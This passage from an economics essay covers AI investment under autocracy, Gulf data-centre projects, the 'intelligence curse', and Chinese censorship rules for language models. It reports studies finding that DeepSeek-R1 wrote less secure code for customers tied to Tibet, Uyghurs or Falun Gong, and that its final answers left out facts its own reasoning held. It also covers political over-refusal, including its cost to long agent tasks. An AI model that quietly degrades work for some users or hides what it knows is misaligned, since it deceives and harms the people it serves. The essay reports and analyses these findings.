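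k ≥ f × s

If k is 100 and f is a quarter, the party can include up to 400 investors. At that size each member has a one in four chance of losing out, which may be acceptable if the investment pays well. If the party were any larger, the ruler would do better by robbing everyone. Outsiders expect him to rob them, so they do not invest.

Gehlbach and Keefer think this helps explain China's growth after Mao. Deng Xiaoping introduced clearer rules for promoting officials, and the party let more of them read its internal news reports, so they could see how it treated their colleagues. Local officials then reinvested the profits of the village enterprises they controlled. Outsiders became safer later, as information spread and people began suing the government. They brought 9,934 cases in 1989 and 98,000 in 1998, and won 35 per cent of all cases over that period.

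They also compared autocracies between 1975 and 2004. Private investment was higher by about one percentage point of GDP where the ruling party was ten years older, against a median of 12.5 per cent. The association with foreign investment was less than a third as large and not statistically significant, as one would expect if parties mainly protect insiders. But a party's age is a rough measure of how well it restrains its leader, and a party may last longer because the economy is doing well. The age of China's ruling party also did not protect Ant in 2020.

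Party membership did not protect Ma either. In the model, membership protects an investor only if the ruler threatens many members at once, and Beijing mostly dealt with the big companies one or two at a time. Boix and Svolik (2009) add that rulers abandon power-sharing institutions when the balance of power shifts strongly in their favour. Xi had removed many of the limits on his own power before the crackdown began. Party rule can evidently protect investors for decades, but only while other leaders are strong enough to resist the ruler. Blattman and colleagues found lower private investment under personalist rulers with one of their measures, which fits this account.

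### What AI would change

Data centres are easy to seize because they are enormous, cannot move, and depend on a power supply that the government can cut off. Gehlbach and Keefer expect rulers to take more easily from mines and oil wells than from services and small businesses, which are harder to monitor. An internet company used to consist largely of programmers, who could resign or emigrate. As AI companies put more of their money into buildings and machines, rulers can take from them more easily, as they can from mines.

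But the machines lose value quickly. Suppose a seized site earns 30 in its first year and the interest rate is 8 per cent. If the site earned 30 every year for ever, as a hydroelectric dam roughly might, it would be worth 375. If its income fell by 30 per cent a year because newer chips did the same work more cheaply, it would be worth only about 79. A ruler who depended on foreign suppliers might also be unable to replace the chips, because the suppliers or their governments could refuse to sell to him after a seizure. He therefore has less to gain from seizing a data centre than from seizing an oil field, and more reason to keep investors willing to pay for the next one.

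The short life of chips also helps investors, who can hope to recover most of the cost within a few years. The buildings, power stations and transmission lines, however, take decades to pay for themselves. An extractive state might therefore find private investors for its chips but have to build its own power supply, which China already does well.

More capable AI would make rulers more tempted to seize AI companies. At present, a ruler who took over an AI company would lose much of its value if the researchers left, which may be one reason Beijing kept the founders of Manus in the country. If AI systems did the research, the ruler would acquire them with the company.

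Rulers also need a good reputation less when they can get money elsewhere. North and Weingast cite Edward I of England, who confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century once Italian merchants could lend to him on a larger scale. Chinese state funds could have a similar effect. They make AI companies less dependent on private investors' trust, so the government has less to lose by damaging it. The government would then have to choose projects as skillfully as private investors do, and the growth arithmetic suggests that mistakes would slow growth considerably in an economy built mainly on machines.

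### Political risk in democracies

AI companies in free countries also face governments that change the rules after the money has been spent. Intel had already started building American chip factories when, in August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the company in return for grants it had promised. Intel agreed, but was in a weak position to refuse. Changing US export rules have also made it hard for Nvidia to plan production.

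The closest parallel to Manus is TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see the app banned. ByteDance could read the law, lobby against it and challenge it in court, none of which was possible with a one-line order from Beijing. The Supreme Court still upheld the law in January 2025.

Independent courts protect investors less when a government claims that national security is at stake, because judges seldom feel able to second-guess it. Disputes about advanced AI will often involve national security, unlike most disputes about shops or restaurants, because governments see AI as a source of military power. Free countries could therefore lose part of their advantage in attracting investment in the industry that matters most for future growth, even if extractive states became no more trustworthy.

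## AI investment by the Gulf monarchies

Oil made the rulers of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) rich without requiring much work from their citizens. It still pays for more than half of the Saudi budget. The Emirati economy now earns more from trade, finance and tourism than from oil, but foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do most of the work. Neither country has a parliament that can overrule its ruler. The two countries are the closest existing examples of states that get most of their income from what they own, and AI might make such states more common. Both are now investing oil wealth in data centres.

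### What they have announced and built

During President Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such project outside the United States. At full capacity, it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power consumption, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

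The first phase of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*) that the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the campus, were due to open by the end of the year.

G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala founded in 2024 to buy stakes in AI companies and data centres, many of them American. MGX has raised $49 billion through an AI fund and aims to hold more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

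Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. The fund now owns 51 per cent and the state oil company Aramco owns the rest. In September 2026 Humain's target was 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026), but in November it was 3 gigawatts (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). All the data centres in the kingdom, including those that do no AI work, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026. In October Humain agreed with Nvidia to add 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

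Humain's recent financing falls well short of what its capacity targets would cost. At Stargate UAE's cost of about $30 million a megawatt, 1.9 gigawatts would cost $57 billion and 3 gigawatts $90 billion. The financing consists of about $2.6 billion from Humain's two shareholders, up to $667 million in state loans and a $2.5 billion fund that it still has to raise. Together these would pay for roughly 190 megawatts. Humain could borrow more once it has customers, but Hancock quotes an adviser who says the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state money. Humain plans to sell shares to the public by 2029.

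Most of the new loan money is for power infrastructure. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $373 million will pay for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt, while up to $293 million will buy chips that need about 25 megawatts. Building the extra capacity now is sensible if customers arrive, since power connections take years to build. If customers don't arrive, Humain will own a grid with forty times the capacity the deal's chips require.

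### How the rulers reassure investors

American companies invest in these countries even though no parliament or independent national court could stop the ruler from taking their property. One reason is that the state puts up much of the money. For example, G42, a company controlled by the ruler's family, is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. If the ruler seized the buildings, he would mostly be taking them from G42, not from the American companies.

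The UAE also has special zones with imported law. The Dubai International Financial Centre opened in 2004 with its own commercial laws and English-language courts. Abu Dhabi Global Market, which opened later, applies English common law directly, and judges from Britain and other common-law countries hear its cases. Federal criminal law still applies in both zones, but federal civil and commercial law does not. Companies outside the zones can agree to bring their contract disputes to these courts, so a bank that finances a data centre elsewhere in the country can have an experienced foreign judge interpret the loan agreement. Saudi Arabia has no close equivalent, but in April 2025 it published a draft law that would let some data centres keep foreign customers' data under foreign law.

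American companies' strongest protection against seizure of their property is probably the rulers' dependence on them for new chips, software and engineers. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and Washington could freeze those assets if Abu Dhabi seized American property. The rulers' promises to these companies are therefore credible even though nobody inside the country can enforce them.

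But the protection covers only investors with a powerful government behind them. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel, and later said they had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements. The government called the detentions an anti-corruption campaign. Few of the detainees had a public trial, so other Saudi investors could not tell what would keep their property safe.

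The zones also depend on the rulers who created them. In September 2021 Dubai's ruler issued a decree abolishing the arbitration centre that the Dubai zone ran with a London institution. Companies that had named the centre in their contracts received no warning. Dubai transferred the cases to another centre, which limited the harm, but the companies had no way to block the change.

### Chip licences and missiles

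Dependence on American partners also exposes the Gulf states to American politics. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department allowed Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, may also receive them in the UAE. Everyone else there, including other state-owned companies, still needs a licence.

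If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, their permission expires and they have to apply again, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. An autocracy's ruling family may therefore give up control of the country's leading AI company so that the company can keep buying chips. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption. In November 2025 Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Humain, and it can refuse the next request.

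Good contracts also cannot protect data centres from military attack. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran attacked Gulf countries that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that American troops use.

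According to The Straits Times, the UAE will now probably spread the rest of the campus across several sites and is considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that work has continued in both countries. But the risk of war deters long projects in the same way as the risk of confiscation, because an investor loses as much in either case. The war damage is not evidence against the Gulf's institutions, since Iran would presumably have attacked a democracy that hosted the same bases.

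### The intelligence curse

Oil states have often neglected or repressed their people, a pattern that researchers call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have the same effect in any country. Governments and companies invest in people largely for the revenue that people's work brings in. Once machines do the work, those in power lose this reason to provide good schools, roads and courts.

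Suppose that national income is 1,000, that workers earn 600 of it, and that the state takes 30 per cent of wages in tax. A schooling programme that costs 4 and raises wages by 5 per cent adds 30 to wages and 9 to revenue, so even a selfish ruler pays for it. If AI reduces total wages to 100, the same programme adds 5 to wages and only 1.5 to revenue. A selfish ruler would then cancel it, however rich the state had become, whereas voters would keep it because the whole gain of 5 still exceeds the cost.

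Drago and Laine therefore have to explain why voters would lose control. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, offers a reason in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Almost all states in the past five thousand years were autocracies, and democracy became common only in the two centuries after industrialization began. If industrial conditions made democracy possible, for instance by letting workers threaten strikes and revolts, it may disappear once automation ends those conditions.

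Garfinkel's historical argument is hard to test because industrialization happened only once, and literacy, nationalism and new political ideas spread at the same time. Most of the autocracies he counts were very poor farming societies, so they may be a bad guide to countries far richer than today's.

The political scientist Carles Boix (2021) gives more weight to wealth. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, he reports that 75 per cent of the countries in the richest fifth were democracies in the postwar period, compared with 9 per cent of those in the poorest two fifths. He argues that people accept losing an election when they have little to lose from the winner's policies. In his account, inequality makes the rich more afraid of taxes, while growth makes them less afraid because each extra dollar matters less to them. They are also less afraid when they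 can move their wealth abroad, which makes AI a worrying case because a data centre cannot move.

Boix expects the main division under full automation to be between capital owners and everyone else. He thinks elections could still push governments in rich democracies to respond. He is more pessimistic about poorer countries, whose factories may move back to rich countries and whose governments have weaker democratic habits.

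### What oil does to governments

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that exported more oil were less democratic, even after controlling for income and region. He suggested that their governments avoid demands for representation by keeping taxes low, buy support with public spending, and pay for strong security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubted that oil was the cause of authoritarian rule. The Saudi and Abu Dhabi ruling families, for example, were in power before anyone found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used records going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past and with resource-poor neighbours. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as their resource income grew, and some of their tests suggested the opposite.

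Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. They found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. If this is right, the danger comes from rulers receiving the income directly rather than from the resource itself. AI profits in the Gulf would go largely to rulers and their companies, whereas in the United States they go to private shareholders, and an elected government decides how much to tax.

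The evidence on how natural resources affect growth is also mixed. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) reviewed 43 studies, of which about 40 per cent reported a negative effect, 40 per cent no effect and 20 per cent a positive one.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had parliamentary government and universal suffrage long before its first big oil discovery in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, puts the proceeds into a national fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund each year. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception and attribute it to the strength of its democracy before oil. But Norwegians also kept working and paying ordinary taxes, so their government continued to depend on them. Norway therefore shows that voters can control a huge windfall, but not that they could do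 so if their work were worth almost nothing.

The Gulf states contradict the simplest version of the intelligence curse, in which a government's generosity depends on whose work it needs. Saudi Arabia spent about 15 per cent of its 2025 budget on education, and Emirati citizens receive generous public services. A ruler may pay for these things to stay popular or to prepare for a time after oil. The foreign workers who build the data centres get much less, although the economy depends on them far more. Garfinkel's concern still applies, because a ruler with automated police would have less reason to spend money on staying popular.

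### From oil wealth to frontier growth

The Gulf monarchies show that a state can be rich without inclusive political institutions, at least if it has enough oil for a small population, but not that such a state can keep growing. According to World Bank figures, Saudi income per head, adjusted for inflation, is below its level in the late 1970s. The population has roughly quadrupled since then, and oil production has not kept up.

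Data centres may not make money as easily as oil. Aramco can produce a barrel for less than $5 and sell it for many times that. A data centre owner has to buy chips at Nvidia's price, replace them within a few years and compete with rivals all over the world. Unless the Gulf's cheap energy and land are a lasting advantage, much of the profit will go to the companies that design the chips and models.

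The Gulf does some AI research. In 2023 a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, a language model that briefly led a popular ranking of open models before American and Chinese ones overtook it. Humain has developed Allam, an Arabic model, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). But most of the planned capacity will run other countries' technology. That could still produce fast growth in an economy that grew mainly by adding machines, as long as the foreign suppliers kept selling. Better evidence of frontier growth would be Gulf companies selling their own models or chips abroad without state money behind them.

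### Whether free countries could follow

Free countries still depend heavily on their citizens' work. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If AI greatly reduced wages, the federal government would have to collect much more from AI companies and their owners, as Norway does from oil companies. Those companies would have a strong reason to resist higher taxes and a great deal of money to spend on resisting them.

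This outcome is not inevitable. Boix's argument about elections applies as long as they remain fair, and AI cheap enough for ordinary people to own could let many of them keep earning a living. Drago and Laine recommend spreading AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions. Timing probably matters most. Norwegians had secure political rights before the oil money arrived, and voters will find it easier to win a share of AI profits while employers and governments still need their work.

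## Censorship rules and Chinese language models

The Gulf monarchies will mostly run AI that other countries designed. China develops its own and requires the companies that build it to keep politically unwelcome answers from the public. If this censorship makes AI worse at ordinary work, an extractive state will gain less from AI than a free one. If it affects only answers about politics, the state may get most of the economic benefit while keeping its censorship.

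### What the rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. AI services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The final rules were milder than the April 2023 draft, according to the law firm DWT's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023).

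The detailed tests are in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China put into force in November 2025.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing data sources | Reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Filtering training data | At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items must pass a manual check |
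| Testing answers | At least 90% must be acceptable, using a bank of 2,000 or more questions |
| Testing refusals | At least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |

A company can't pass the test with a model that refuses every political question, because the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history. The standard lists 31 risks, and many of them, such as sex discrimination and leaked trade secrets, also worry American developers.

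Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Its translators at Georgetown University doubt that the regulator can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But companies need to pass the tests to register, as the Slovak research institute CEIAS explains in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered.

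The regulator also checks models after release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the company BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources and others tightened their filters. Companies that break the rules face penalties under laws including the Cybersecurity Law, and an amendment in force since January 2026 raised that law's maximum fines.

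### Where a company pays

The first drawback is lost training data. If 6 per cent of a website's million pages break the rules, a company that follows the standard drops the whole site, including 940,000 harmless pages.

The company then pays people to write and check examples that teach the model what to refuse, and it must retest the model after every important update. Once the service is running, the company screens what users type, which takes computing power and sometimes blocks an innocent question. The expense is modest for a company that can afford to train a large model.

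Delays in approval could do more harm. A two-month wait matters little for a new car, but rivals can overtake a language model within a few months. The registration counts don't show how long companies wait, so this harm is hard to estimate.

### Knowledge withheld and knowledge lost

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

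The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot be its main cause. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which suggests the rules matter. But ChatGLM also began as a university project, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023.

Refusals do not always mean censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about foreign ones, but in some responses counted as refusals, the model simply did not recognize the person.

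The models still contain much of the missing knowledge. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave accurate, detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including some about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Asked in Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright, but its final answers left out or rewrote facts that had appeared in its written reasoning.

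If the censorship filters did not remove even Tiananmen from the training data, they probably removed little about subjects such as chemistry. This helps a government that wants both censorship and capable AI.

### Effects on questions about other countries

The damage spreads beyond China's own politics. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately, on topics ranging from food to human rights. On the ten most sensitive topics, official Chinese positions replaced much of the answer 24 per cent of the time in English and 59 per cent of the time in Mandarin.

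| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | about 14% | about 14% |

All four models gave clear answers about most economic and technological topics. But Kimi in particular did badly on corruption, protests and elections, which a company would want to understand before building a factory abroad. Qwen's low figures suggest that a developer can comply with the censorship rules without such large side effects, though Qwen did worst of all on countries' policies towards Taiwan.

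These percentages are rough because CEIAS asked each question once and used Claude, an American model, to score the answers. It also accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various providers, some of which may add their own instructions.

### DeepSeek's code for sensitive customers

Code is a better test of side effects, because a program that handles payments has nothing to do with politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment with 50 coding tasks. CrowdStrike gave each task to DeepSeek-R1 with 121 different descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second AI model then graded the security of the code.

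Serious flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs written without any such description, and in 27.2 per cent of those written for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is about eight more flawed programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike calls it an increase of almost 50 per cent. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

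Each description produced only 250 programs, and among 121 descriptions a few would look bad by chance. But the bad results clustered around subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The grading model's labels for which code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91 per cent of 85 cases, so its error rate was about as large as the effect it was used to measure. These errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common for some customers than for others.

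CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write bad code. It suggests that political training may have led the model to associate certain names with bad things in general, and so to behave badly when those names appeared.

The economic cost of this flaw is tiny as long as few customers mention such names. If 1 per cent of requests mentioned them, all with the Tibetan error rate, the overall share of flawed programs would rise from 19 to about 19.1 per cent. A more serious worry is that similar flaws may exist where nobody has looked, since nobody intended this one.

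### Researchers cut off from foreign sources

The best evidence that censorship slows invention predates language models. In January 2010 Google, which had about 40 per cent of the Chinese search market, announced that it would stop censoring its results there, and it soon withdrew its search service. Chinese engineers could still use Baidu, but it was poor at finding foreign documents. Baidu once returned a parcel's tracking number when researchers searched for an American patent by number, whereas Google returned the patent.

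Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, compared Chinese companies that had cited foreign patents before Google left China with companies that had not. The first group's innovation fell behind in quantity and quality, and the drop lasted. Estimates in the online appendix, which dates the change to 2012 as a check, imply roughly 30 per cent fewer patents and almost 40 per cent fewer citations for the first group, relative to the other companies. Some of that gap could reflect faster growth among the other companies, for instance because of patent subsidies.

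Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, also found a decline among economists. They compared economists in mainland China with those in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and found that output on the mainland fell by about 28 per cent after Google left. It fell by 39.5 per cent among the most-cited quarter and by 20 per cent among those with foreign co-authors, who could presumably ask their colleagues for what they could no longer find.

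These losses are large, but China's battery and car industries later reached the technological frontier. Losing Google evidently made inventors less productive but did not stop them from catching up.

AI could reduce the economic harm from this kind of censorship. When a government drives out a search engine, its engineers lose access to foreign patents as well as political content. A language model can explain a foreign patent to an engineer and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen, so the government can censor politics without cutting off technical information. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, but its engineers can now ask capable domestic models technical questions.

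### Travel limits for AI staff

Beijing also restricts foreign travel by AI researchers. Since early 2026, some leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). It is unclear how many families this affects.

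New border rules took effect on 15 September. They let Chinese officials stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). The internet regulator says the rules do not target ordinary travellers.

These travel limits may keep talented people in China in the short run. But researchers who can't travel will find it harder to keep the foreign contacts that seem to have protected some economists after Google left China. Ambitious students may also decide to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission to travel. It is too early to measure either effect.

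### How good Chinese models are

In late 2026 the strongest public models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models were some months behind, but they led among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July CEIAS wrote that Chinese models perform well on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had already matched leading American models in January 2025, and Pan and Xu report that it did so at a fraction of the cost.

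Some of this performance may depend on American models. In September 2026 the Chinese regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which cited Gizmodo. If they had, users who thought they were judging a Chinese model may sometimes have been judging Claude.

Censorship is unlikely to be holding Chinese language models back much, because they lag by only some months and Chinese companies' far smaller computing capacity could explain part of that. The effect of censorship could still be larger than the lag, because China's many good engineers may be making up for some of the losses.

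The chip shortage makes the harm from censorship hard to isolate. The United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, and China's content rules took effect ten months later. Both affected the same companies, so comparing Chinese models from before and after 2023, or Chinese models with American ones, would mix the two effects.

A cleaner method is to compare two versions of one model, made with the same chips. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. It reported that the new version did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. Political tuning therefore seems to have done little harm to R1's performance in those subjects. But this method can't detect harm from filtering the training data, because retraining a finished model doesn't restore the documents that were filtered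 out.

Perplexity's work also shows that foreign users can remove the controls from open weights, though many won't bother. CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own computers, without DeepSeek's website or filters, and the model still refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. It often planned the whole program before declining. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's censorship also passes to smaller models trained on its answers. Companies that serve the Chinese public cannot remove the controls.

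### Longer tasks and social questions

Refusals may do more damage as AI takes on longer jobs. An agent that wrongly refuses one step may leave a whole project unfinished, whereas a chatbot's wrongful refusal loses only one answer. If each step had a one in a thousand chance of setting off a political refusal, and any refusal ended the job, a job with 200 steps would fail 18 per cent of the time and one with 2,000 steps 86 per cent of the time. An agent that could try another route would fail less often, and most engineering work would contain far fewer triggers than this.

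Companies can also avoid part of the problem. The 2023 rules apply to services for the public, so a laboratory that designs batteries can internally use a model with fewer controls.

Research on society is harder to protect from censorship, because the sensitive facts are often the ones that matter. A model that avoids discussing whether business owners fear the state would struggle to explain the recent fall in China's private investment. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, supported the suppression of parents who protested and defended limits on news coverage. The parents and journalists were a source of information about the poisoning, so an official who followed this advice would learn less about it.

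Better reasoning will not necessarily make a censored model's answers more complete, because DeepSeek's reasoning already contained facts that were missing from its answers. The government could give its own economists an uncensored model, but they would be under the same pressure as other officials to please their superiors.

### Political pressure in democracies

Elected governments have also tried to influence what models write. In March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, India told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models. It dropped the requirement two weeks later. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A company that ignores the order can still sell to other customers.

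American models may also avoid some political subjects without orders from the US government. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which leading American models often refused to criticize authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticized democratic ones. The summary attributes this difference to training data and safety measures.

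But American models do not all lean the same way. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that the American models differed significantly in how they treated progressive values. An American economist who suspects that one model is avoiding a subject can ask a rival company's model, or a Chinese one, the same question.
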